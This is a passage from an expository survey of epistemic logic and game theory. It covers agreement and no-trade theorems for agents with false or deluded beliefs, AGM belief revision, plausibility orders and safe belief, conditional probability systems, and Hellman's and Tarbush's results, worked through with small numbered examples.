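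This assumption is less convincing for Dora and Frank. People most naturally learn how others behave in each state by experience, but from the same experience Dora would learn that she loses more often than she wins, and Frank that he has never won a bet. The assumption seems most plausible for people who know one another's habits well but rarely face the same decision twice.

Neeman objects that in models without partitions, a statement such as "trader 1 believes that trader 2 is rational" has no formal content, because only the modeller can describe the error. He keeps partitions and a common prior, and adds states in which a trader acts against his own interests. In his example, a trader reads the news on his way to work and is usually at his desk by nine, but if he is late, a junior colleague may buy an asset instead of selling it. Others can trade even if nobody is late, because it is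 enough that some traders suspect that others may suspect lateness, and so on. Neeman proves that trade of any volume can then be common p-belief, together with everyone's rationality, even when p is close to 1. But if rationality is common knowledge, neither trader can strictly prefer trading to not trading.

The measure of harm is also open to question. Dora's loss of $1/7 is an average over states, taken before she learns anything. Dekel and Gul argue in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that the reasons for assuming players share a model do not justify assuming they have a prior over its states. They therefore have doubts about any notion that depends on such a prior, such as efficiency before the players receive their information. This objection matters less if the bet is repeated and the probabilities are frequencies, since Dora then loses real money over time.

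Experiments offer some support for the view that faulty processing leads to speculation. Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, gave people exchange tasks in which the no-trade theorems predict that nobody should trade, and removed possible sources of error to see which mattered. Imprecise information processing, imperfect attention and incomplete assessment of the decision all contributed to trade, to varying degrees, but overconfidence did not. This fits Geanakoplos's approach better than the idea that people trade because they think they are smarter than others. Neeman set out to formalise that idea, although his traders doubt other people's rationality without overrating their own.

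## False beliefs and how they are revised: plausibility orders

Dora and Frank misread what they learned, but neither of them ever knew anything false, so they never had to take anything back. The same is true of any agent with a partition. If it learns that a true event E has occurred, its cell Π(ω) shrinks to Π(ω) ∩ E. Whatever held throughout the old cell also holds throughout the new one, so the agent's knowledge of the facts can only grow. (It can lose knowledge about itself. Someone who learns that the card is a 2 used to know that she did not know this, and now she does know it.)

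Stalnaker (1996) observes in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that if all of a player's beliefs are of this kind, there is "no room for belief revision". Such players are certain only of necessary truths and of their own states of mind. They cannot be certain that another player is rational unless that is a necessary truth.

KD45 allows beliefs to be false, but it is not enough by itself to model how they are revised. If Anne mishears a 9 as a number from 5 to 8 and the dealer then shows her the card, none of the states she considered possible is left. Every event holds throughout the empty set, so by the definition of belief she now believes everything, including contradictions. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, conclude that the model needs more structure to handle this problem. It has to specify which of the excluded states Anne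 should return to.

### The AGM postulates and Grove's spheres

In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of belief revision, which logicians call AGM after their initials. Stalnaker traces the earliest formulation to William Harper in 1975. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences. When the agent learns a new sentence φ, the revised set must meet eight conditions.

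| Postulate | In words |
|---|---|
| Closure | The agent believes everything that follows from its revised beliefs |
| Success | The agent believes φ |
| Inclusion | The agent believes nothing that does not follow from φ and its old beliefs together |
| Preservation | If φ does not contradict the old beliefs, the agent keeps them all |
| Consistency | The revised beliefs are consistent, unless φ is itself a contradiction |
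| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision |
| Subexpansion | Whatever the agent believes after learning "φ and ψ" follows from ψ and what it would believe after learning φ |
| Superexpansion | If ψ does not contradict what the agent would believe after learning φ, then after learning "φ and ψ" it believes all those consequences |

AGM also covers contraction, in which the agent stops believing a sentence without coming to believe its negation. An agent can revise by φ in two steps, first giving up "not φ" and then adding φ. The most controversial condition on contraction requires that an agent who gives up a sentence and then adds it back recover all its old beliefs.

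These conditions favour small changes, but they leave open which beliefs the agent should give up. Suppose Anne believes that Bob took the first train and that it is running on time, and then finds that he has not arrived. She can drop either belief, or both, without violating any of the postulates.

In 1988 Adam Grove pictured the choice using nested spheres of states. The innermost sphere contains the states compatible with the agent's beliefs, and each larger sphere adds states that the agent finds less plausible. When the agent learns E, it takes the smallest sphere that overlaps E and believes whatever holds throughout the overlap. Grove proved that the revisions that can be described this way are exactly those that satisfy the AGM postulates. Nested spheres amount to a ranking of the states, with each state ranked by the smallest sphere that contains it.

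### Belief inside knowledge

Van Benthem and Smets combine such rankings with partitions. Within each cell, the agent ranks the states by plausibility. Ties are allowed, but any two states in a cell are comparable, and every non-empty set of states in a cell has at least one most plausible member. (If there are finitely many states, this last condition holds automatically.) Let best(E) be the set of the most plausible states in E. At state ω the agent

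- knows F if Π(ω) ⊆ F,
- believes F if best(Π(ω)) ⊆ F, and
- believes F conditional on E if best(Π(ω) ∩ E) ⊆ F.

An agent's beliefs conditional on E are the beliefs she would have about the facts after learning E. When Anne hears that the card is between 5 and 8, she may have misheard, and the card may be a 9, so her cell should be {5, 6, 7, 8, 9}, with 9 ranked least plausible. She knows that the card is at least 5 and believes that it is at most 8. If the dealer shows her a 9, she believes that it is a 9.

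Knowledge still depends only on the cells, so it satisfies S5. Belief satisfies KD45. The set best(Π(ω)) is never empty, so beliefs are consistent. The set is the same at every state in a cell, so the agent would have the same beliefs at each state it considers most plausible, and both introspection axioms follow. The truth axiom fails at any state ω outside best(Π(ω)). The agent also believes whatever it knows, and it always knows what it believes, because the states at which it believes F form a union of cells.

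The ranking also explains the last two AGM postulates. If some of the most plausible states in E belong to F, those states are the most plausible in E ∩ F, so learning E and F together has the same effect as learning E and then adding F to the resulting beliefs. If none of the most plausible states in E belongs to F, F contradicts what the agent would believe after learning E, and superexpansion does not apply. Subexpansion then holds trivially, since everything follows from a contradiction.

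### A surprise in a cell of four states

Suppose Anne knows that Bob is coming on one of two trains. If the first is on time, he will arrive by noon; otherwise he will arrive later. Her cell contains four states, listed here from most to least plausible.

| State | Bob's train | Running | Arrives by noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | first | on time | yes |
| b | first | delayed | no |
| c | second | on time | no |
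| d | second | delayed | no |

At first Anne believes that Bob took the first train, that it is on time and that he will arrive by noon. At noon he is not there, which excludes state a. The most plausible remaining state is b, so she still believes that he took the first train, but now believes that it is delayed. She keeps the belief about which train he took because she finds a delay more plausible than a change of plan. If she had ranked c above b, she would have kept the belief that the trains are on time and given up the belief that he took the first train.

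Anne then reads on the railway's website that all trains are on time today, which excludes b and d and leaves only c. She returns to her original belief that Bob's train is on time, but gives up the belief that he took the first train, which she had kept after the earlier surprise.

If c is the true state, everything Anne learned was true. Yet the first piece of news made her replace a true belief, that Bob's train is on time, with a false one. She had held the true belief because she mistakenly thought the state was a. No rule that depends only on the ranking can prevent this, because Anne's ranking at c is the same as at b, where the same news improves her beliefs. Van Benthem and Smets give a similar example with three states.

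Anne's belief that Bob took the first train is less vulnerable. It is a strong belief, meaning she finds every state where it is true more plausible than every state where it is false, so she would keep it after learning anything compatible with it. Her belief that Bob's train is on time is not strong, because she ranks b above c.

Stalnaker uses the ranking to define a kind of knowledge weaker than knowledge in S5. On this definition, an agent knows E if E is true and the agent believes it and would continue to believe it after learning any truth. This holds exactly when E is true at every state in the cell that is at least as plausible as the true state. To see why, suppose E is true at all those states. Any true event contains the true state, so the event's most plausible states in the cell are at least as plausible as the true state, and E is true at them. Conversely, suppose E is false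 at some state ω' in the cell that is at least as plausible as the true state ω. If the agent learned that the state was ω or ω', it would no longer believe E.

Van Benthem and Smets call this attitude safe belief. At c, Anne safely believes only what holds at a, b and c, for instance that Bob is not on a delayed second train. At a, she safely believes that he took the first train. At d, she does not safely believe this, because it is false there, but she thinks the state is a and so believes that she does. Negative introspection therefore fails for this kind of knowledge. Anne can tell exactly what she believes, but she cannot always tell whether a belief is safe, because that depends on which state is true, and she cannot determine that by introspection. Positive introspection still holds, and Stalnaker identifies the resulting logic as S4.3, which lies between S4 and S5.

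Stalnaker's *On logics of knowledge and belief* (2006) examines such connections between knowledge and belief. He defends a notion of belief as subjective certainty, where believing something means believing that one knows it. Anne's beliefs fit this description because, at her most plausible states, whatever she believes is also safe.

### Learning that something is true, and finding it more plausible

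So far Anne has treated each piece of news as certain and deleted the states that it excludes. A public announcement has the same effect. She can never return to a deleted state, so deletion suits only sources that cannot be wrong. With a less reliable source, she can keep all the states and change their order. Van Benthem and Smets call information hard if it is used to delete states and soft if it is used only to reorder them.

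Suppose that before noon a friend tells Anne that Bob took the second train. In a radical upgrade, she moves all the states where this is true above the rest and otherwise keeps the old order. In a conservative upgrade, she moves only the most plausible of the states where it is true to the top.

| How Anne treats the report | New order | Bob's train, if she then learns of a delay | Bob's train, if she learns instead that it was the first |
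|---|---|---|---|
| As certain | c, d | second | no state left |
| Radical upgrade | c, d, a, b | second | first |
| Conservative upgrade | c, a, b, d | first | first |

Anne's beliefs immediately after the report are the same in all three cases and differ only when she learns something else. The AGM postulates do not determine which order she should adopt, since they cover a single change of belief and do not specify how the ranking itself should change.

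The right choice seems to depend on where the reports come from. Suppose the friend also tells Anne that Bob's train is delayed, and she makes a radical upgrade each time. Her order is then d, b, c, a. If she learns that the train is on time after all, she will still believe that Bob took the second one. That is reasonable if she heard the two reports from unconnected people. But if the same friend made both, one false report is a reason to doubt the other, and Anne's ranking of four states doesn't record who told her what. Stalnaker (2009) argues in *Iterated Belief Revision* that little of substance can be said about repeated revision without representing information about sources. The remedy, as in the Monty Hall puzzle, is to enlarge the states so that each includes what the friend said and whether the friend is reliable.

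### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

The success postulate requires an agent to believe what it has just learned. The postulate can fail for sentences about the agent's own beliefs. Suppose that before noon someone trustworthy tells Anne, "Bob took the second train, and you don't believe it." This is true at c and d, so Anne deletes a and b. She now believes that Bob took the second train, which makes the second half of the sentence false. Anne should believe that the sentence was true when she heard it, but not that it is true now.

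AGM avoids the problem by considering only beliefs about the world. Board (2002), in *Dynamic Interactive Epistemology*, allows agents to learn about beliefs and can still keep the success postulate because his model is static. In a statement about what Anne would believe on learning something, "Anne believes" refers to the beliefs she has before she learns it.

The same distinction matters for conditional sentences. Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929 that people judge "if A, then B" by adding A to what they believe and seeing whether B follows. Gärdenfors later proved that this test is incompatible with the AGM postulates if we treat such conditionals as ordinary beliefs. At the beginning, Anne accepts "if Bob's train is on time, he took the first one", because a is her most plausible state with trains on time. After noon she rejects it, because a is ruled out and c is now the most plausible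 such state. Yet the news that Bob is not there does not contradict any of her initial conditional beliefs, which she knows by introspection. We must specify whether the conditional concerns her beliefs before or after the news. Van Benthem and Smets show that a version of Ramsey's test holds once the logic distinguishes the two.

### Several agents

In a game, players need to consider how others would react to moves that nobody expects. Suppose Alice can either end a game at once, which gives her and Bob $2 each, or let Bob move. Bob can then choose r, which gives them $3 each, or d, which gives them $1 each. If Alice expects Bob to choose d, she should end the game. But if she knows that she will end it, Bob doesn't move at any state in her cell, so her cell doesn't represent what he would do if she let him move.

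Game theorists usually deal with this by attaching a strategy for Bob to each state. Samet (1993), in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information*, objects that "Bob would choose d if he could move" then becomes an arbitrary label, unconnected to the event that Bob chooses d. He keeps the partitions and adds a rule that maps an agent's cell and a hypothesis to a cell representing what the agent would know if the hypothesis were true. The resulting cell must overlap the hypothesis, and if the agent's original cell already does, the rule leaves it unchanged.

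Suppose the example has three states, "Alice ends the game", "Bob chooses r" and "Bob chooses d", and each is a separate cell of Alice's partition. Under the hypothesis that Bob moves, the rule might take her from the first cell to the third, where Bob chooses d. Alice then has good reason to end the game. It can also be common knowledge that both players are rational, because Bob never moves and so never does anything irrational. Common knowledge of rationality therefore does not guarantee the backward induction result, which is that Alice should let Bob move because he would choose r.

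Samet proves that players reach this result if they share the hypothesis that everyone would act rationally at each point in the game if that point were reached. Halpern (1999), in *Hypothetical knowledge and counterfactual reasoning*, replies that we do not need a new notion of hypothetical knowledge for this, because we can define it from ordinary knowledge and a standard counterfactual operator.

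Stalnaker instead gives each player a plausibility order. If Bob expects Alice to end the game and she lets him move, his order determines what he then believes about her, including whether he still thinks she is rational. Alice can have beliefs about Bob's order, so she can predict how he would revise his beliefs.

Board supplies a formal language for such models, with sentences like "Alice believes that Bob would believe ψ on learning φ", and a complete set of axioms. He lets an agent's plausibility order vary from state to state, so agents need not know how they would revise their beliefs. If we add full introspection and require that agents never rule out the true state completely, the axioms describe exactly Stalnaker's models. Agents can also learn about one another's beliefs, as when a court hears an expert's opinion. Board's language cannot express what someone believes after learning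 first φ and then ψ. He points out that this matters less in games where players remember everything, because each observation a player makes implies all the earlier ones, so revising once on the latest is enough.

Baltag and Smets (2008), in *A qualitative theory of dynamic interactive belief revision*, add events that agents perceive differently. In an example that van Benthem and Smets use to explain the method, a coin lies covered on a table, and Alice and Bob both believe it shows heads. Bob secretly looks and sees heads. Alice finds it most plausible that nothing has happened, less plausible that Bob looked and saw heads, and least plausible that he looked and saw tails. We pair each state of the coin with each event that could have occurred in it. Alice ranks these pairs first by the plausibility of the event and then, if the events are equally plausible, by her old order of the states.

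| Alice's ranking | Coin | What Bob did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | heads | nothing |
| 2 | tails | nothing |
| 3 (the true state) | heads | looked |
| 4 | tails | looked |

Alice falsely believes that Bob does not know which side is up. If she later learns that he looked, she excludes the first two states. She still believes that the coin is heads up, and now believes that Bob knows this.

This rule can also reproduce different policies for revising beliefs. For a radical upgrade, the modeller includes two events, "the report is true" and "the report is false", and makes the first more plausible. The policy then depends on how plausible the agent finds each event. But the rule always gives priority to the latest event, so a single report can outweigh a lifetime of evidence. Van Benthem and Smets acknowledge that more cautious methods of learning may be preferable.

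### When the evidence had probability zero

A Bayesian who gives the four states in Anne's cell positive probabilities can conditionalise on all the news in the example. But such an agent is certain only of what it knows, so it is never certain that Bob took the first train. If Anne is certain that the state is a, she gives probability 0 to the event that Bob has not arrived by noon, so she cannot conditionalise on it.

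Conditional probability systems solve this by giving the agent a probability distribution for every event E that it might learn, instead of deriving them all from one prior. Let p(A | E) be the probability of A after learning E. The system requires that p(E | E) = 1 and that, whenever A ⊆ E ⊆ F,

p(A | F) = p(A | E) × p(E | F)

If p(E | F) is positive, dividing by it gives conditionalisation. If it is zero, both sides are zero whatever p(A | E) is, so the agent can start again with a new distribution.

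With finitely many states, we can write such a system as a ranked list of distributions that give positive probability to different states. When the agent learns E, she conditionalises the first distribution in the list that gives E positive probability. For example, suppose Anne's first distribution gives a probability 1, her second gives b probability 3/4 and c probability 1/4, and her third gives d probability 1. At noon she turns to the second distribution and thinks it three times as likely that Bob is on the delayed first train as that he is on the second train.

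If we treat belief as probability 1, this list can serve as a plausibility order in which b and c are tied. The order alone shows that Anne has no settled belief about the train at noon, and the probabilities also show what odds she would accept. Stalnaker combines the two by adding probabilities to his rankings.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and Marciano Siniscalchi applied conditional probability systems to games in 1999. In their construction, each player has such a system for the facts, another for the other players' systems, and so on without end. Board points out that the construction assumes players have full introspection, including about how they would revise their beliefs, and lets them condition only on events they could observe in the game. His own models avoid both restrictions, but they represent only what the players believe, not how probable they think it is.

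## Agreement and contagion among agents with false beliefs

When Anne misheard a 9, the mistake affected only her own beliefs, but a mistake can spread among people who learn from one another. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (Hellman, 2013) shows how, using a story about two traders who are also named Anne and Bob. They have the same partitions of nine equally likely states as in the card example. A company's earnings are about to rise only in states 4 and 9, so the good news is the event E = {4, 9}. Each day, each trader buys shares if they give E a probability of at least 0.3 and sells otherwise, and each sees what the other does.

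Bob feeds his signal into a device that should show which of his cells, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}, contains the true state. The device is faulty and shows {4, 5, 6} when it should show {1, 2, 3}. Neither trader knows this. Suppose the true state is 2.

| Day | Possible for Anne | Her probability for E | Anne | Possible for Bob | His probability for E | Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1/4 | sells | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 | buys |
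| 2 | 4 | 1 | buys | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 | buys |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | buys | 4 | 1 | buys |

If Bob had believed that the state was 1, 2 or 3, he would have sold on the first day. Anne therefore rules out these states when she sees him buy, which leaves only 4. From Anne's sale that day, Bob learns only that the state is not 9. But on the second day she buys, which she would not do in state 5 or 6, so he rules these out too. By the third day both are certain that the state is 4 and want as many shares as they can get. Other traders copy them, and a bubble develops.

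If the device had worked, Bob would have sold on the first day. Anne would have concluded that the state was 1, 2 or 3, and both would have gone on selling, which is the right decision.

Dora and Frank lost money through their own errors, but Anne reads her own signal correctly and does the right thing on the first day. She goes wrong because she assumes that Bob has read his signal correctly too. If she had instead thought that the device makes this mistake with probability r, then after seeing Bob buy she would have given state 4 a probability of 1/(1 + 3r), or about 77% if r is 10%. She would still have bought on the second day unless r was above 7/9. A little doubt would not have stopped the error from spreading, but it would have kept her from becoming certain, so later evidence could still have changed her mind.

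Aumann's theorem depends on similar assumptions about other people. Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* lists four that the proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. Two of them are that people have common knowledge of which prior they share, and common knowledge that everyone updates it by conditionalisation. Weakening these assumptions can let people with a common prior agree to disagree.

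### Updating a prior on a false belief

Bob's beliefs on the first day satisfy KD45, the logic of consistent beliefs with full introspection. Let Π(ω) be his cell at ω, the set of states at which he has the same beliefs as at ω, and let P(ω) be the set of states he considers possible at ω. With the faulty device, his cells are {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Throughout the larger cell he considers only 4, 5 and 6 possible, so 1, 2 and 3 are deluded states, meaning that he rules each one out when it is the actual state.

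A longer version of the paper, Hellman (2012), shows that an agent that misreads signals has KD45 beliefs as long as it only mistakes a signal for one that it reads correctly. If Bob instead mistook each of two signals for the other, he would lack positive introspection. On receiving one of them, he would consider possible only states with the other, and in those states he would have different beliefs.

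Conditionalising on a cell cannot produce beliefs like Bob's from a prior that gives every state positive probability, because it never removes the true state. Hellman therefore defines delusional revision, which conditions the prior on P(ω) instead of Π(ω). At ω, the agent gives a state ω' the probability

p(ω') / p(P(ω)) if ω' ∈ P(ω), and 0 otherwise

even if this means giving 0 to ω itself. A delusional prior is a distribution from which delusional revision produces the agent's beliefs at every state. A standard prior produces them by conditionalising on the cells.

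Suppose there are three states, all in a single cell of an agent's partition, and at each state the agent gives state 1 probability 0 and the others 1/2 each. Conditionalising on that cell changes nothing, so the only standard prior is (0, 1/2, 1/2). Under delusional revision, however, the prior probability of state 1 does not matter, provided states 2 and 3 are equally likely. There are therefore infinitely many delusional priors, since any distribution (1 − 2x, x, x) with 0 < x ≤ 1/2 is one, including (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

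An agent who starts from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) will always end up giving state 1 probability 0, so its posteriors do not average to its prior. It could not hold this prior if it knew how it would update. Bob is in the same position. He initially considers state 1 as likely as any other, and expects his device to tell him if it occurs.

### Common belief in a disagreement

We define common belief like common knowledge, with belief in place of knowledge. Let C(ω) be the set of states reachable from ω in one or more steps, where each step goes from a state to one that some agent considers possible there. An event is common belief at ω if it contains C(ω). When beliefs can be false, C(ω) need not contain ω.

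People with a common delusional prior can still agree to disagree. Suppose three states are equally likely. One person never rules anything out, and another always rules out state 1. The first person always gives the event A = {1, 2} probability 2/3 and the second always gives it 1/2, so these probabilities are common belief at every state.

They could also bet on A. If the person who rules nothing out pays the other $7 and receives $12 when A occurs, that person expects to receive $8 and the other expects to pay out $6, so each expects to gain $1. If the common prior gives the true frequencies, the person who rules out state 1 will lose $1 on average.

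Aumann's proof fails when agents can have false beliefs. Suppose an agent's posterior for A is common belief at ω, and let U be the union of the sets that the agent considers possible at states in C(ω). Any two of these sets are either identical or disjoint, so by the sure-thing principle the posterior is p(A | U). With partitions, U equals C(ω) for every agent, so all the posteriors are equal. But if an agent has false beliefs, U leaves out the states in C(ω) at which the agent is deluded, and these can differ between agents. In the example, U is {1, 2, 3} for one person and {2, 3} for the other.

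The posteriors are all equal again if the common prior gives probability zero to every state at which any agent is deluded, because leaving these states out then makes no difference. This is Samet's condition on the prior. He argues that an agent who "knows" something considers it true, so its prior should exclude the states where it is false.

In the 1997 working paper *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, the philosopher Collins proves a similar theorem for common belief but denies that it has any force. He calls a state a blindspot for someone who would rule it out if it were true. I cannot coherently believe that I am mistaken in thinking that it is raining, but I can easily believe that you are. Even if I have to give my own blindspots probability zero, that is no reason to do the same with yours. The theorem requires both of us to exclude both sets of blindspots, and Collins thinks that people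 who have beliefs about each other's beliefs have no reason to do so. He thinks the problem with Aumann's theorem is the truth axiom, because it hides this difference between my view of my own beliefs and my view of yours.

Collins illustrates this with beliefs that have the same structure as those in the three-state example, but he explains them differently. In his version, one person has the prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the other has (0, 1/2, 1/2), and both update correctly. Hellman gives both people the prior (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and has one of them update on something false. The posteriors are the same in both versions, so we cannot tell from the posteriors whether the two people started with different priors or one of them updated on something false. Brandenburger and colleagues found the same ambiguity in games between players who misread their information.

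Collins notes that many Bayesians would say agents should give their own blindspots probability zero in advance, because otherwise the agents would think it possible that they will later be certain of something false. But he also suggests that agents who think this may just be acknowledging their own fallibility with appropriate modesty. Hellman's agents can avoid the question of whether to assign probability zero, because they need not know which states are their blindspots.

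Another reply is that people cannot be wrong about how things seem to them. On this view, Bob learns only that the device shows {4, 5, 6}, which is true. He then has a partition, but he is still mistaken, because his prior gives probability zero to the device being faulty. Collins objects that we want agents to have beliefs about the world, not just about appearances, and that getting from one to the other is notoriously difficult.

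### Errors about the disagreement itself

Two people can also disagree completely without having any common belief that they do. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, give the example of a game theorist who knows that his name is spelled "Harsanyi". Someone else is certain that it is "Harsaniy" and that this spelling is common belief between them. Representing this requires the true state and an imagined one in which the name is "Harsaniy" and both people know it. In both states, the person who misspells the name considers only the imagined state possible.

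At the true state, one agent is certain of a claim and the other is certain it is false. But the chains of belief that start there lead to the imagined state, where the two agents have identical beliefs. Anything that is common belief at the true state must also hold at the imagined state, so no disagreement can be common belief.

Bonanno and Nehring's result that such agreement is equivalent to a common prior therefore still holds without the truth axiom, but only in a weak sense. In this example, the common prior gives the imagined state probability 1 and the true state probability 0, so it accounts for what the two people would believe in a situation that only one of them thinks they are in.

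Many uses of the common prior assumption require a prior that gives the true state positive probability. Bonanno and Nehring prove that such a prior exists exactly when the two people do not agree to disagree on any aspect of their beliefs, neither has a false belief, and it is common belief that neither has. To see why the last two conditions are necessary, suppose the prior gives the true state positive probability. Anyone who conditionalises on a cell containing that state also gives it positive probability, and so does not rule it out. Every state that this person considers possible must also have positive prior probability, so the same argument applies at those states, at the states considered possible there, and so on.

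People can also be wrong in thinking that they agree to disagree. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring's 1997 survey, it is sunny, and one person is certain of this and certain that it is common belief, so he sees nothing to disagree about. The other gives sunshine a probability of 1/3 and believes it is common belief that she gives it 1/3 and he gives it 1/2. She is therefore convinced that they agree to disagree. Since they have no common belief in any disagreement, their beliefs at the true state still pass the weak test for a common prior.

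### A theorem for people who may be wrong

Hellman's theorem does not require that anyone be right at the true state. There is strong common belief in truth at ω if nobody is deluded at any state in C(ω). It is then common belief that nobody has false beliefs, though this common belief may itself be mistaken. There is weak common belief in truth at ω if C(ω) contains at least one state at which there is strong common belief in truth. In that case, if we keep asking what Anne thinks Bob may think Anne may think, we can reach a set of states in which everyone is right, and further questions of this kind lead only to states in that set.

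The spelling example has weak but not strong common belief in truth at the true state. One person is deluded at the true state, which the game theorist considers possible, but nobody is deluded at the imagined state. The example with posteriors of 2/3 and 1/2 lacks even weak common belief in truth, because one of the two people is deluded at state 1, which can be reached from every state.

The theorem is that if agents have a common delusional prior and there is weak common belief in truth at ω, then it cannot be common belief at ω that everyone expects to gain from a bet. The proof reduces the problem to one about partitions:

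1. Choose a state ω' in C(ω) at which there is strong common belief in truth, and let R = C(ω').
2. Nobody is deluded at any state in R, and at these states everyone considers only states in R possible. Within R, the sets that each agent considers possible therefore form a partition.
3. Delusional revision within R is then ordinary conditionalisation, so the common delusional prior, restricted to R and rescaled, is a common prior in the standard sense.
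4. If a bet is commonly believed at ω to be attractive to everyone, it is attractive to everyone throughout C(ω), and hence throughout R. The no-betting theorem for partitions rules this out.

The same argument shows that commonly believed posteriors for an event A must be equal, since everyone's posterior in R is p(A | R).

Hellman also states the converse, that there must be a common delusional prior if there is no such bet at ω, but this does not follow from his definitions. His proof takes a common prior for R and gives every other state probability zero. Delusional revision is then undefined at any state where an agent considers only states outside R possible.

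A case with four states shows that the converse can fail. In state r, two people are certain of r. In states x and y, both know that the state is x or y, but one thinks these equally likely and the other thinks x twice as likely as y. In the fourth state, which is the true one, the first person is certain of r and the second believes that the state is x or y. There is no common delusional prior because they disagree about x and y. But r can be reached from the true state, and no bet can appeal to both people when they are certain of r. So no bet is commonly believed to be attractive.

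If, at every state, either everyone is deluded or nobody is, then there is strong common belief in truth everywhere. In this case, a common delusional prior exists if and only if there is no state at which people commonly believe that they all expect to gain from some bet. Hellman notes that this equivalence is close to an earlier result of Bonanno and Nehring.

### When errors prevent a bet

Hellman's last example has two people who would bet against each other if they made no mistakes. There are seven states, and we can call the two people Ida and Jim. Their partitions are

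Ida: {1}, {2}, {3, 4, 5}, {6, 7}

Jim: {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7}

They have different priors, given here as relative weights. The payments are Hellman's multiplied by 32.

| State | Ida's prior | Jim's prior | Jim pays Ida |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | $8 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | −$192 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | $96 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 | −$4 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 | $1 |
| 7 | 4 | 2 | $1 |

If both read their signals correctly, Ida expects to gain $8 at state 1, $8 at state 2, $10 in {3, 4, 5} and $1 in {6, 7}. Jim expects to gain about $10.67 in {1, 2, 3, 4} and about $0.67 in {5, 6, 7}. Both expect to gain at every state, so it is common knowledge that they both expect to gain.

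Now suppose both misread what they learn in states 3 and 4. Ida takes these states for 5, so she is certain of 5 whenever the state is 3, 4 or 5. Jim takes them for 1 or 2, so in states 1 to 4 he thinks 1 and 2 are equally likely and no other state is possible. Ida now refuses the bet in {3, 4, 5}, where she expects to lose $4.

No other bet can be commonly believed to attract both of them. Their priors disagree only about states 3 and 4, since each gives the other five states equal weights. Neither ever considers 3 or 4 possible, so the disagreement doesn't affect their posteriors, and Jim's prior now serves as a common delusional prior. Everyone is deluded at 3 and 4 and nobody is deluded anywhere else, so the theorem applies.

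The errors prevent this bet by removing from consideration the states that Ida and Jim disagree about, but do not bring their opinions closer together at those states. At state 3, Ida is certain that the state is 5 and Jim is certain that it is not. Suppose Jim would pay Ida $1 at state 5, Ida would pay Jim $1 at states 1 and 2, and neither would pay at any other state. At state 3, both are willing to bet. Ida, however, is certain that Jim will refuse, because at state 5 he would expect to lose. Jim is certain that Ida will refuse, because at states 1 and 2 she would know she would lose. The theorem rules out bets that people commonly believe to be attractive to everyone, but not a bet like this one, where each side is surprised that the other accepts.

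### Exchanging opinions without suspecting an error

In the 2012 version, Hellman also considers what happens if two people who misread their signals take turns announcing their opinions. He assumes that nobody suspects anyone of misreading a signal, and that at every state there is at least one state that both people consider possible. Under these conditions, they always agree after finitely many announcements.

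To see why, take any state that both people initially consider possible. Each has exactly the beliefs they would have at that state if they had read their signals correctly. The exchange therefore goes just as it would between two error-free people at that state, and it ends in agreement for the same reason. This also explains the bubble. Anne initially considered 1, 2, 3 and 4 possible, and Bob considered 4, 5 and 6 possible. The only state in both sets is 4, so both traders behaved exactly as they would have if the state had been 4, and neither could have detected the error from that behaviour.

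Ida and Jim have no such state in common when the true state is 3. If Ida announces that she is certain of state 5, Jim cannot conditionalise on her announcement, because he has already ruled out every state in which she would make it. He needs something like a plausibility order to decide what to believe next. Such a contradiction would have helped Anne and Bob by showing that at least one of them was wrong.

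### Decisions based on false beliefs

Samet extended the agreement theorem to decisions using the principle that people should follow the better informed. Tarbush (2011), in *Generalisation of Samet's (2010) agreement theorem*, applies this principle to KD45 agents, who may be wrong about who is better informed. Tarbush keeps Samet's uninformed dummy agent but requires it to consider possible every state that any other agent considers possible. If the actions of all these agents are common belief, the actions must be the same.

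Tarbush finds one consequence of this worrying. Suppose one agent is always certain that p is true, another is always certain that it is false, and the dummy considers both possible. The dummy believes that each of the others is better informed, so it has to copy both. The other two must then act alike despite their opposite beliefs. Either their decisions have nothing to do with p, or they have to act as if they did not know whether p is true. When beliefs can be false, an agent can be more certain without being better informed, so the advice to follow the better informed is much less appealing.

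Tarbush therefore also proves a theorem for two agents without a dummy. It requires a "grain of agreement", meaning that from every state a chain of beliefs leads to some state at which both agents consider the same states possible. At that state, each believes that the other has the same information. If it is common belief that one will do x and the other y, the advice for the first is also to do y, so x and y must be the same. The condition excludes the example about p, because the two agents there never have the same beliefs. It also implies weak common belief in truth, since neither agent is deluded at the states both consider possible. With partitions the condition has little use, because it holds only if the two agents have the same information everywhere.

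False beliefs also offer a way to answer Moses and Nachum's objection to Bacharach's theorem, that detective Columbo could not possibly have Maigret's information. Tarbush's later paper, *Agreeing on Decisions*, adds imaginary copies of the states. In each copy, one agent is secretly more ignorant than before, while everyone else's beliefs stay the same. When that agent is Columbo, he considers all four of the original states possible, and only those, but Maigret still believes that Columbo has ruled out a suspect. Columbo believes this about himself too, because he has ruled one out in every state he considers possible.

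Columbo is therefore wrong about his own knowledge in the copies, so negative introspection fails there. This removes the contradiction that Moses and Nachum found, since their argument depended on Columbo noticing that he had ruled out neither Y nor Z. Under Bacharach's principle, if Columbo would make the same decision in each of several cells, he would also make it if, without realizing it, he could not tell those cells apart. The agreement theorem follows as before, because the copies affect only what people would decide if they were more ignorant, and no one considers a copy possible.

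## Correct information, wrong calculation: biased and bounded updating

People can also go wrong after taking in their information correctly. An agent may know exactly which cell contains the true state and still assign the wrong probabilities to the states in that cell. Aumann suggested that people may disagree because they suspect each other of such mistakes.

### Redescribing errors as a wrong prior

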